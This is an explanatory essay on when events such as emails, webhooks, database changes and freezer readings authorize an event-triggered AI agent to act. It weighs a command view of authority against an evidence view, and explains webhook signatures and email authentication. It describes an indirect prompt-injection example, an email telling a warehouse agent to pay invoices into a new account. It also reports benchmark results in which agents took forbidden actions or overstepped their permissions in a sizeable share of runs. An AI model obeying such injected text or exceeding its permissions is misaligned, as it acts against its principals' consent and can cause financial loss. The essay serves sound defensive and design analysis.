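# Which environmental events should count as authorization for an autonomous agent to act

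## How an event comes to start an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools that let it read files, send messages, change records or move money. Many agents start when a person types a request. An event-triggered agent starts when something else happens, such as a payment clearing, an email arriving or a freezer warming up. Nobody makes a request at that moment, so nobody gives the agent permission then either. Its principal, the person or organization it acts for, must have given any permission beforehand. Whoever sets up the agent therefore decides, knowingly or not, which events bring that permission into force and for which actions.

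An event is something that happens in the world or in a computer system. A notification is the message that reports the event, and it may be false, late, duplicated or missing. The payload is the notification's content, such as the body of an email. A trigger is a configured link that starts an agent when a given kind of notification arrives.

A hypothetical agent runs a cold-storage warehouse, and one morning it receives four notifications. An email gives new bank details for a supplier. A webhook, an automatic message from one web service to an address at another, reports that an invoice has been paid. In the company database, the row for a second supplier now contains the word "approved". A freezer normally kept at −20 °C reports −5 °C. The agent can label things, draft messages, call a technician, pay money out, and stop or restart a compressor. It seems harmless to label the email but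 reckless to pay money into the new account. The freezer is harder to judge because the stock may spoil if the agent does nothing.

### Rules that fire on events

Software reacted to events long before language models could. *Active Database Systems* (Paton and Díaz, 1999) surveys databases built for this purpose and gives the example of a railway that wants to add a coach to a train whenever the number of spare seats a month ahead drops below a threshold. A passive database only carries out commands from users or programs, so the railway must either build the check into every booking program, which scatters one policy over many pieces of software, or run a separate program that checks the seat numbers periodically. Checking too often wastes computing time, while checking too rarely means the railway adds the coach after it has turned customers away. An active database monitors the seat numbers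 itself, so the railway doesn't need either workaround.

The database usually responds to events with event-condition-action rules. The event is something that happens at a point in time, the condition examines the context in which it happened, and the action is what the database does if the condition holds. In one of the survey's examples, from air traffic control, the event is an update to an aircraft's position. The condition is that another aircraft is now less than 5,000 distance units away and was more than 5,000 away before the update, so the rule fires when the two come within that distance and not at every update afterwards. The action is a message to the controller, who decides what the aircraft should do.

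Some rules have no condition and respond to every event of their kind. Others require a combination, such as A followed by B, five As within an hour, or an interval without A. The last kind would be useful in the warehouse, because ten minutes without any reading from a freezer may deserve more attention than one odd reading. If two As come before one B, it can be unclear which A the B belongs to, just as a bookkeeper with two open invoices for the same amount and a single payment notice may not know which invoice was paid. Paton and Díaz describe four policies for settling this.

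The service IFTTT ("if this then that") brought the same idea to people who do not program. A user links a trigger in one service to an action in another, and the resulting applet runs whenever a new event of that kind appears. IFTTT gives the full order as trigger, queries that fetch extra information, filter code, delay, and action. Filter code serves as the condition and can, for example, keep a light off when its owner comes home at noon. Data from the trigger can fill blanks in the action, so a rent reminder can include the time the trigger fired.

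In both cases, whoever writes the rule also specifies the action, so the event is sufficient permission for that action every time it occurs, until someone changes the rule. The rule may be unwise, but anyone who reads it can see what it allows.

### When a language model picks the action

Several companies now offer agents that start this way. Anthropic launched its version in April 2026 with *Introducing routines in Claude Code* and has since renamed routines "scheduled tasks", although some have no schedule. Cursor's *Automations* run coding agents in response to code changes, Slack messages, webhooks, error reports and incident alarms. ChatGPT can respond to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, and OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* tells the user to review three fields when creating such a task: Trigger, Condition and Prompt. This is the same structure as the database rule, except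 that an instruction in ordinary language replaces the action, and the model works out what to do.

How freely an agent can respond to an event depends on its tools. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a trigger sends the agent a payload and the agent chooses one or more actions in response. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the agent can choose only from actions its author has defined. The author therefore knows in advance which actions are possible, but not which ones the agent will choose.

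Will Larson's series *Building an internal agent* (2026) describes a home-made agent for the staff of the company Imprint. When a notification comes in, ordinary code finds its configuration, loads the matching prompt, the approved tools and any attached files, and sends the prompt and the list of tools to a language model. The model proposes tool calls, and the code coordinates them until the model stops proposing any or reaches a limit on tool use.

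One of the workflows went wrong without any attacker. Engineers at Imprint posted proposed code changes in a Slack channel for colleagues to review, and the agent was supposed to put a "merged" emoji on those that needed no more attention. The model could look up the status of every change, but it sometimes put the emoji on changes that hadn't been merged, and then nobody looked at them. lethain responded by replacing the model with a fixed script where a workflow needs more reliability or speed, though new workflows still start with the model. For a trigger with one right response, that amounts to going back to the older kind of rule.

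The payload also matters more than it used to. In an IFTTT applet, it can fill in a blank in an action the user has already chosen. A stranger's malicious email attachment may end up in a cloud folder, but it cannot turn "save this file" into "send money". A language model reads the payload as text alongside its real instructions, so the payload can influence which tool it calls. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the agent's principal puts instructions in material the agent reads. The email with the new bank details might also include an instruction for the warehouse agent to pay all open invoices into the new account today, without waiting for a reply.

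Products differ in how far they separate instructions from data about the event. Copilot Studio lets the author put instructions in the payload, next to the event data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes text that arrives with a call to a scheduled task and wraps it in a block that labels it as untrusted data. Anthropic says the task will treat this text as inert unless the user's saved prompt refers to it. Many useful prompts will refer to it, since a task that investigates alarms, for example, has to read the alarm.

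### Who can cause each kind of trigger

Whether to trust a trigger depends partly on who could make it fire. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) gives each IFTTT trigger an integrity label based on who could cause the event. The most trusted events are those that only the user can cause. Next are the weather and the time of day, which outsiders can hardly manipulate if an authoritative source reports them. Events inside a home or among a limited online audience are less trusted, and events that some unknown group or anyone at all could cause are the least trusted. A rule violates the paper's integrity policy when a less trusted trigger drives a more trusted action. For example, one rule let the voters of a photography forum choose the wallpaper on a user's phone.

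Of 19,323 published rules, around 50% broke the integrity policy, a parallel policy on secrecy, or both. That figure is easy to over-read. It counts leaks of private information together with outside control, the labels are broad, and some of the offending rules probably do just what their users want. The question behind the labels carries over to agents all the same, and the answers run roughly as follows:

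- A webhook can come from anyone who knows the address and holds the secret key that goes with it. Cursor and Anthropic both issue such a key. The intended holder may be a monitoring tool, but the people who can read that tool's stored secrets can use the key too, and so can a thief.
- An email can come from anyone in the world who has the address. ChatGPT's Gmail trigger responds to new messages, and TechRadar notes that narrowing it by sender or subject is optional.
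- A chat message or an emoji reaction can come from anyone with access to the channel. That is usually a smaller circle, though it can grow. At Imprint, lethain first had the bot listen only where someone had invited it and later had it join new channels automatically.
- A database change can come from any person or program with write access. The same goes for shared documents, such as a page that moves from "draft" to "ready for review".
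- An event in a code repository can come from a stranger if the repository is public. Cursor therefore refuses to run most of its pull-request triggers on changes proposed from an outsider's copy of the code, because running external code with the repository's permissions is unsafe. It makes an exception for changes that have already become part of the repository.
- A sensor reading can come from anyone who can affect the sensor or its surroundings, and also from a fault. Surbatovich and colleagues imagine a rule that opens a window when the house gets too warm. A burglar who finds the fuse box outside can switch off the air conditioning and wait.
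- A schedule fires by the clock, so outsiders cannot normally cause it. Whoever can edit the schedule can.

The person who triggers an agent often did not write what the agent then reads. At Imprint, an employee can turn a Slack thread into a ticket by adding a particular emoji, but other people may have written the thread. A schedule is about as safe as a trigger can be, but a scheduled agent may still read text from strangers. One use Anthropic suggests is a task that runs every weeknight and reads the issues opened since the last run, some of which come from strangers if the project is public. Write access to a database is also a weaker barrier than it looks when an agent does the writing. Microsoft mentions an agent that fills new database rows with information from incoming emails. Someone without access to that database can therefore get text into it by sending an email, and a second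 agent that watches the table will start working on that text.

### Event, notification, claim and permission

Talk about triggers tends to run four things together: the event, the notification of it, the claims in the payload, and the permission to act. Microsoft's description of its own workflow begins with a trigger that registers that an event occurred. For a new row in Microsoft's own database that is close enough. For a freezer it is not, because all that reaches the agent is a number from a probe. The warehouse's four notifications come apart like this:

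| Notification | Event it should report | Claims in the payload | Permission in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with new bank details | The supplier changed its bank account | The new account number, and that the sender speaks for the supplier | May the agent pay into the new account? |
| Webhook about an invoice | Somebody paid the invoice | Which invoice, how much, when | May it label the invoice as settled? May it spend the money? |
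| Database row | Someone with the right to do so approved the supplier | The supplier's status is "approved" | May it pay that supplier's bills? |
| Freezer reading | The freezer warmed up | The temperature is −5 °C | May it call a technician? May it restart the compressor? |

Some of the confusion comes from the arrival of a message being an event too. If the agent's only task is to label incoming mail, the email's arrival is all it needs, whether or not the supplier really changed banks. Paying into the new account depends on a different event, the change of banks, and the email is only somebody's claim that it happened. Similarly, the database row did change, but a clerk may have clicked on the wrong line, or a program may have copied the word "approved" from a form that the supplier had filled in.

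An accurate notification can also mislead an agent. The webhook about the invoice may arrive twice, and an agent that counts payments by counting messages will then record one payment as two. The probe may be next to a door that someone has propped open for a delivery, in which case −5 °C is the correct temperature of the air around the probe but a poor indication of the temperature of the frozen goods at the back.

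Permission differs in kind from the other three because a notification can't supply it, however accurate it is. According to Anthropic's documentation, a trigger firing shows only that an authorized session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier. The prompt counts as the agent's assignment, but not as approval or consent for actions during the run. An IFTTT applet doesn't need separate approval, because its user chose the action together with the trigger.

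Suppose a technician checks with a hand thermometer and finds −5 °C at the back of the freezer as well. The event took place, the notification was genuine and the claim is true. The agent might also have working access to the compressor through the account of whoever set the agent up. It is still authorized to restart the compressor only if someone entitled to make that decision has allowed it.

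## Where the authority to act comes from

Whether the warehouse agent may restart the compressor depends on which of two rival views of authority is right. On the command view, the event is itself an order, so the warming freezer authorizes a restart just as a manager might. On the evidence view, all the authority comes from a principal who has given a standing instruction, which is advance permission of the form "when this happens, you may do that". The event only shows that the instruction's condition holds.

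The command view fits much ordinary automation. When spare seats run low, the railway's database adds a coach without further permission. Firefighters leave when the bell rings without asking who authorized it. The view also makes an agent easy to audit, since the log of events is also a log of orders.

If events are commands, as the command view holds, then anyone who can cause an event can command the agent. A burglar who switches off the air conditioning at the fuse box would be giving a valid order to a window that opens when the air conditioning stops. A defender of the command view could reply that only events with a configured trigger count as commands. But the principal sets the configuration, which determines which events count and what they allow, so the defender has conceded most of the evidence view.

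### The argument for the evidence view

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. An agent may act for a principal only if the principal, or someone the principal has put in charge, has agreed to it.
2. Agreeing is something that people and organizations do. Freezers, payments and database rows cannot do it.
3. A stranger can issue an instruction, for instance by email, but cannot agree on the principal's behalf.
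4. A principal can agree in advance and attach a condition, such as "if a freezer warms up, call the technician".
5. A notification can support the belief that the condition holds.
6. So when an agent rightly acts on an event, its permission comes from the earlier agreement, and the notification only helps to show that the agreement now applies.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Law Institute's account of agency, in which a principal "manifests assent" to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The paper adds that an agent can break this relationship without doing any damage. In its example, Emily asks an agent which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some itself. She loses only a few promotional emails, but she had asked only for suggestions.

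Premise 2 can hold even though some events are decisions. When a manager clicks "approve", the click can be a command, but the agent doesn't see it. The agent sees a row containing the word "approved", which is only evidence that somebody gave a command, because the row may be there for other reasons.

Premise 4 matters more than it may seem, because the principal also chooses the condition. The condition can be an event in the world, as in "Call a technician when a freezer warms up", or a notification, as in "Call a technician when the probe reads above −10 °C". A broken probe can satisfy the second condition as well as a warm freezer can. The two views agree in practice when the condition is a notification, which is why the command view works for labelling mail. They disagree when the principal cares about the event behind the message, as with the supplier's new bank details.

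If an instruction tells an agent to act when a certain event occurs, and the agent acts in good faith on a false reading that it has occurred, then strictly speaking the agent had no permission, because the condition was never met. Under agency law, however, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action. This seems the better test for software too, since a program can only weigh the evidence it has. How much evidence is enough presumably depends on the action, with more needed for a payment than for a phone call.

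### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

An email from the principal is an awkward case for the evidence view. If the warehouse manager writes "pay the new supplier today", the event is a command. But the agent receives only a message that appears to come from the manager, and the two largest American developers of AI agents have had to decide how much authority such a message has.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them. An email that the agent fetches with a tool therefore has no authority, even if the manager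 wrote it. If the manager has already told the agent to carry out requests from a particular address, an email from that address works as a command, but its authority comes from the earlier instruction.

A source with no authority is different from a source ranked last. In an account of how it trains its models, OpenAI ranks sources by trust in the order system, developer, user and tool. A ranking only settles conflicts, so an instruction from the lowest source would still be followed if it conflicted with nothing. For example, the manager has probably never told the agent *not* to pay all open invoices into a new account this afternoon. Under the Model Spec's rule, a stranger who asks for this has no authority, even if no one has forbidden it.

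A choice of message format can undo the protection. OpenAI defines the user role as input from users "or a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and unquoted plain text in a user message has the user's authority. A developer who pastes a webhook's payload into such a message without marking it as untrusted in effect gives that authority to whoever wrote the payload.

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier text and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Controlling side effects used to be a root rule and is now a principle that users can explicitly override, which Mowshowitz regrets. A new note bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. In an example from the revision, reported in KIberblick's *OpenAIs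 Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an agent that pays invoices automatically should ask before paying if the bank details have changed, so a standing instruction to pay a supplier apparently doesn't authorize payment to a new account.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains nearly the same rule. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Instructions from anywhere else, including documents, search results and tool outputs, count as information, not directives. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, then decide based on what its principals want. An approval passed along by another AI agent counts only as a report that somebody approved.

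Both companies thus take the evidence view of content an agent reads. OpenAI spells out how a principal can delegate authority to such content, whereas Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment about what its principals want. Neither rule helps much with a saved prompt such as "handle incoming mail", because the principal's own instruction is vague.

### Vague instructions and unforeseen emergencies

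An instruction to "look after the freezers" surely covers calling a technician. It may cover restarting a compressor, and it probably doesn't cover selling the stock before it spoils. Under the evidence view, the agent relies on what the principal said, but that may not be enough to decide. OpenAI expects a model in such cases to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling side effects, so the model always has to guess at some of the limits of its authority.

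People and models can disagree about what a permission covers even when they have the whole record. In one task from Zhang and colleagues, a performer asked an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator thought the extras went beyond the permission, while the AI judge thought they were harmless context. A principal can reduce such disputes by listing what the agent may do alone. OpenAI built this into its always-on agents, called dots. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users set goals for a dot and define what it can do on its own, and that a separate check comes before it acts.

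No list covers everything, though, and emergencies seriously challenge premise 1. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a railway put a horse in a livery stable after nobody came to collect it from the station. The English court made the owner pay, although he had never agreed to the expense. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a company sold a delayed load of tomatoes that was going bad. It lost in court because it could have asked the owner first. The American Law Institute's older restatement of agency law has a similar rule. If something unforeseen happens and the agent cannot practicably reach the principal, the agent may do what it reasonably thinks necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in its care.

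Premise 1 would be more accurate if it said that the law can sometimes supply a permission that the principal did not give. Attributing that permission to the owner's silent agreement seems strained when the owner of the horse went to court to avoid paying. The permission comes from a narrow legal rule, not from the event itself. By analogy, the agent might restart the compressor at three in the morning if nobody answers the phone and the stock will otherwise spoil, but it could hardly order a new freezer. It is unclear whether a court would extend the rule to software.

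Emergencies are also easy to invent, so an agent that allows itself to do more whenever a message sounds urgent will be easy to manipulate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. The revised spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An agent that follows both will often have to limit itself to the smallest step that keeps the stock cold until someone wakes up.

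### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how well agents stay within what their principals have allowed. They collected 44 documented cases of an agent overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the agent isn't permitted to take. In one, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there. The test environment doesn't block the forbidden actions, but there is always a permitted way to finish. They ran four models on every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls), for a total of 6,864 runs.

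The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Forbidden actions were about as common in runs that completed the task, at 19.1%. More reasoning effort made little difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks in which either a malicious injection or an ordinary, benign pressure could lead the agent to exceed its authority. Agents did so in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs with a benign pressure. The benign pressures include an urgent item next to the one the task concerns, an expired instruction that still seems to apply, and a person without authority who makes the extra step sound reasonable. Training may explain part of the gap. OpenAI reports that teaching models to rank instructions by trust makes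 them more robust to injections in tool outputs, but there is no injection to resist when an agent that should pay one invoice finds a stack of overdue invoices next to it.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the simulated principal before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. Consulting may have caused the difference or only been associated with it. The simulated principal was also always available, unlike a warehouse manager. Every task started with a person's instruction, so the figures may not carry over directly to agents that start on an event. The count includes only the actions listed as forbidden for each task, so the agents may have overstepped in ways that nobody recorded.

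Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, left attackers out altogether. Each of their 648 tasks has a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that breaks the rules. An agent that has to draft a follow-up email, for example, already has the contact record it needs, but it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The temptation sits in the data that the tools return, as a remark that makes the next step seem natural without asking for it. The researchers count four ways of overstepping: reading data beyond the permission, using tools beyond it, widening the task, and carrying on for longer than intended. They tested 13 models, six of which appear here:

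| Model | Tasks finished | Runs that overstepped | Finished without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The most common fault was collecting too much data early on. These rates do not reflect everyday use, because the automatic filter passed a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had taken a shortcut. For 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run finished without overstepping, so the tasks generally did not force agents to misbehave. However, a human audit of 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, so flawed tasks may account for some of the drift.

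The two studies seem to disagree about capability. Cao and colleagues found that models which finish more tasks also overstep more, while Zhang and colleagues found no correlation. But three of the four models in AuthorizationBench finished about 95% of their tasks, which leaves little variation in which to find a correlation. The drift benchmark includes models so weak that they seldom got far enough to misbehave. Neither study gives any reason to expect a model to stay within its permissions just because it is better at its tasks.

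### Whose rights the action uses

An agent's access limits how far it can overstep, and a triggered agent usually works with the access of someone who isn't there. Database designers faced this problem long ago. Suppose a clerk may edit the suppliers table but not the payments table, and a database trigger adds a payment whenever a supplier's status changes to "approved". With invoker's rights, the trigger runs with the rights of the person whose change set it off, so the clerk's edit cannot create a payment. With definer's rights, it runs with the rights of the trigger's author, so the clerk's edit can create one.

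MySQL always runs triggers with definer's rights. In PostgreSQL, the function that a trigger calls uses invoker's rights unless its author chooses otherwise. Definer's rights are useful when, for example, a trigger has to record every change in a log that the user making the change should not be able to access directly.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine which of its rights to use for each request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it.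 A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such token to give the compiler.

Copilot Studio's event triggers similarly run on the credentials of the person who made the agent, and Microsoft warns makers that other people may reach data through that access. If the finance manager built the warehouse agent, a stranger's email starts a run with the finance manager's rights, but having those rights doesn't show that the finance manager wants them used in response to that email. Switching to invoker's rights would not solve this, because a freezer that triggers a run has no account, and neither do most of the people who email a warehouse. Triggered agents will therefore mostly run on definer's rights or on their own accounts.

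### When an outsider has relied on the action

Suppose the agent orders stock that nobody wanted. The supplier cannot see the standing instruction and may already have loaded the lorry. Agency law can protect the supplier through apparent authority. A principal must honor a deal if something the principal said or did led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. An action can therefore bind a principal who did not permit it. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the strict legal sense, but the distinction between permitted and binding actions is still useful. A company that has let its agent place orders for a year will probably struggle to disown the next one by blaming a faulty sensor.

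In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with trades that followed a price feed failure at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, after a change of passwords, one of Quoine's programs could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing the orders that kept the market in Ether and Bitcoin supplied. The platform's software then treated some customers who had traded with borrowed funds as short of collateral, and it bought Ether for them at whatever price was on offer. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its own software to offer Ether at about 10 Bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate, when it lacked market data. Trades went through at that price, and Quoine reversed them the next day.

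The court held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. Quoine had argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew they rested on a mistake. Since a program knows nothing, the majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, from the writing of the software up to the trades, and found no such knowledge. Someone applying the evidence view would also look to the person who wrote the standing instruction. But the majority relied on the software being deterministic, so that it did exactly what its programmer had specified. When a language model picks the action, the person who set it up may never have thought about that action. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and considered the mistake obvious.

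The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, drafted by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, attributes an automated system's actions to a person regardless of how the software works. It binds nobody until a state enacts it. The parties to a contract can agree on who that person is. If they haven't, it is whoever uses the system to take the action. The other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew or should have known this. The user's surprise is not enough by itself, so an order for two extra pallets would probably stand even if a faulty sensor caused it. A supplier who receives an order for thirty compressors from a warehouse with four freezers would be wise to confirm it first, because the supplier may not be entitled to rely on it.

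## Checking who sent the event

The warehouse's finance manager might tell the agent to mark an invoice as settled when the payment provider reports that the customer has paid. A report from anyone else doesn't meet that condition, even if the customer has paid. How well the agent's software can check the sender depends on the channel. A webhook usually carries good proof of which company sent it. An email can at best prove which domain sent it. A database change often carries no proof of who made it, and neither do commands in many industrial protocols.

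### Webhooks

A webhook address is usually open to the whole internet. Stripe, a payment company, requires its customers' addresses to be open this way and warns that attackers could send fake events to these addresses to obtain goods or access to accounts. Stripe publishes the network addresses its webhooks come from, so that a firewall can block all others, and it signs every message.

The signature relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, and turns even a slightly different text into a completely different string. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, so it proves nothing about the sender. A keyed hash, or HMAC, also takes in a secret that only the sender and the receiver should hold. If H is the hash function, K the secret padded to a fixed length and m the message, the result, known as the tag, is

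tag = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here ‖ joins two strings, ⊕ combines them bit by bit, and opad and ipad are published constants. The formula hashes twice because, if the tag were H(K ‖ m), common hash functions would let someone who had seen one tag work out a valid tag for a longer message without knowing K.

For the warehouse's payment webhook, the procedure looks like this:

1. When the warehouse registers its address, the provider generates a secret for it and the warehouse stores a copy.
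2. To report a payment, the provider writes the body of the message, notes the time, and joins the two with a full stop in between.
3. It computes the tag over the joined text and sends the body, the timestamp and the tag.
4. The warehouse's server joins the timestamp and body it received, computes the tag with its own copy of the secret, and rejects the message if the two tags differ.
5. It rejects the message if the timestamp is more than five minutes away from its own clock.
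6. It looks up the event's identifier, which is part of the body, and drops the message if it has already handled that event.

Suppose the provider reports at 09:00 that a customer has paid invoice 1042. An attacker who gets a copy of that message, but not the secret, wants the agent to mark invoice 1043 as paid too, or to count the first payment twice.

| Message | Arrives | Tag matches? | Under five minutes old? | New identifier? | Result |
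|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine report on invoice 1042, stamped 09:00 | 09:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Start the agent |
| Forged report on invoice 1043 with an invented tag | 09:01 | No | Not checked | Not checked | Reject |
| The 09:00 report, altered to name invoice 1043 | 09:01 | No | Not checked | Not checked | Reject |
| Exact copy of the 09:00 report | 09:03 | Yes | Yes | No | Drop |
| Exact copy of the 09:00 report | 10:00 | Yes | No | Not checked | Reject |
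| The 09:00 report with its timestamp changed to 10:00 | 10:00 | No | Not checked | Not checked | Reject |
| The provider's own retry, signed again at 10:00 | 10:00 | Yes | Yes | No | Drop |

The forger cannot make a valid tag without the secret, and the altered messages no longer match their original tags. Deno's *HTTP server webhooks* demonstrates this mismatch with a message containing only the action "opened". The server accepts it, but returns "invalid signature" when the same tag arrives with the action "deleted". Exact copies have a valid tag, so a signature alone cannot stop a replay. The server also has to check the timestamp to reject late copies and the identifier to reject early ones.

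The identifier check should come last. If the server recorded identifiers before it checked tags, an attacker who could guess the next identifier could send a fake message with that identifier, and the server would drop the genuine message as a duplicate.

Stripe recommends comparing tags in a way that always takes the same time, because a comparison that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer the more characters are right, which can help an attacker guess a tag one character at a time. The server has to compute the tag over the body exactly as it arrived, since parsing the data and writing it out again changes the spacing and the order of the fields, according to Glean's *Webhook delivery*. The server's clock also has to be right for the time check to work, and setting the tolerance in Stripe's libraries to zero turns that check off instead of making it stricter. Ordinary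 code should do all of this before the model runs, because a model cannot tell from reading a payload whether its tag is correct.

Many providers still invent their own versions of this scheme. Standard Webhooks' *The Webhook Standard* presents a common specification, whose steering committee includes engineers from Twilio, Kong and Zapier. OpenAI follows it for its webhooks. The specification's tag covers the identifier, the timestamp and the body, and Zapier notes that its libraries allow a five-minute tolerance on the timestamp by default. Slack computes its tag over a version number, the timestamp and the body, and recommends the same tolerance.

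GitHub's version is weaker against replays. According to GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries*, the tag depends only on the secret and the body, so there is no signed timestamp to check. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* recommends using the delivery identifier to catch replays, but the identifier is in a header that the tag doesn't cover. An attacker could therefore resend a captured message with a new identifier, and the tag would still match. A receiver can catch these replays by storing the tags it has already seen, since the same body always produces the same tag.

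Some triggers use a fixed token instead of a signature. At Imprint, lethain uses authorization tokens over encrypted connections where possible and otherwise uses the platform's own check, as with Slack. A token is simpler to handle, but the same token is sent with every request and doesn't depend on the request body. Anyone who finds a request in a log file can therefore reuse its token to send any content they like. Slack has deprecated its verification tokens in favor of signatures.

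### Why the same message arrives twice

When a provider sends a notification and gets no answer, it cannot tell whether the notification or the answer was lost. Providers generally prefer to try again and risk telling the warehouse about the same payment twice, since the warehouse may never learn of the payment if they give up. Stripe and OpenAI both keep trying for up to three days. Anthropic makes at most three attempts within a few minutes, and its *Subscribe to webhooks* warns that it then drops the event without signaling the loss.

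Duplicate notifications are normal, so any action that a webhook can start should be safe to repeat. Setting invoice 1042 to "paid" is safe because doing it again changes nothing, but adding €4,800 to the total received would count the payment twice. Language models make this harder because they may respond differently to the same notification, for example by labeling the invoice the first time and writing to the customer the second time. It seems best to drop duplicates before the model starts, so that it never has to recognize them.

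The warehouse would do better to store each event's identifier with the invoice and keep it for good. Svix's *Replay attack*, from a company that sells webhook delivery, says the server needs to remember an identifier only as long as the time window, because the timestamp check rejects anything older. That holds for an attacker's copies but not for many retries, because Stripe signs each new attempt with a new timestamp. A retry on the second day therefore passes the time check. A customer can also ask Stripe to resend an event up to 30 days after its creation. A server that forgets identifiers after ten minutes would treat all of these as new payments.

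Matching identifiers doesn't catch every duplicate. Stripe sometimes creates two events with different identifiers for the same occurrence, and recommends comparing the event type and the object it concerns to detect them. That works for "paid", which should happen once per invoice, but presumably not for "updated", which can happen many times.

If the server records the event's identifier and then crashes before it updates the invoice, it will discard the retry and the invoice will stay open. If it updates the invoice first and crashes before recording the identifier, the retry will add the money again. Within one database, the server can make both changes in a single transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. A bank transfer happens outside the database, so the transaction can't include it. The server can instead send the event's identifier with the payment order, provided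 that the bank refuses a second order with the same identifier.

Stripe also wants servers to confirm receipt before they do slow work, such as updating the invoice. Stripe has no reason to resend a confirmed message, so the server should save the message before it replies.

Even with all these checks, a valid tag proves only that someone with the secret produced the message. That could be the provider, a thief, or one of the warehouse's own staff, since the warehouse has the secret too. The tag would therefore be poor evidence in a dispute with the provider, who could say that the warehouse made the message itself. Stripe lets customers replace a secret and keep the old one valid for up to 24 hours while they update their servers. This overlap is convenient for routine changes, but after a theft it lets the thief keep forging messages until the old secret expires.

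A fresh signature timestamp doesn't prove that the event is recent. In OpenAI's sample message, the signature's timestamp is one minute later than the event, and the gap could be a month for a resent Stripe event. An agent that needs to know when the customer paid has to read the event's time from the payload. It also shouldn't infer anything from the order in which events arrive, because neither Stripe nor Anthropic guarantees to deliver them in the order they happened.

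### Email

The supplier with the new bank details has no shared secret with the warehouse, and neither do most of the people who write to it. Email therefore relies on records that the owner of a domain, such as arcticparts.example, publishes in DNS, the internet's public directory of names. Three standards build on these records:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner list the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving server checks whether the server that is delivering the message is on the list. It looks up the domain in the return address, which most readers never see and which can differ from the domain in the "From" line.
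- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets the sending server sign the body and some of the headers with a private key. The receiving server checks the signature with a public key from DNS, so it can verify signatures but not produce them. The signing domain can also differ from the one in the "From" line.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) connects both checks to the "From" line. A message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM and the domain that passed matches the visible one.

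A strict match requires the two domains to be identical, while a relaxed match only requires them to belong to the same organization's domain, as billing.arcticparts.example and arcticparts.example do.

Anyone can put arcticparts.example in the "From" line. These checks let the receiving server detect the forgery, but it may still deliver the message. The domain's owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails DMARC, or can express no preference. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) leaves the decision to receivers. Some legitimate mail also fails. A trigger that fires on every new message can therefore fire on one that failed, so the agent's software needs to look up the result, which the receiving server normally records in a header. A forger can write a similar header into the message beforehand, so the software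 should trust only the one its own mail server added.

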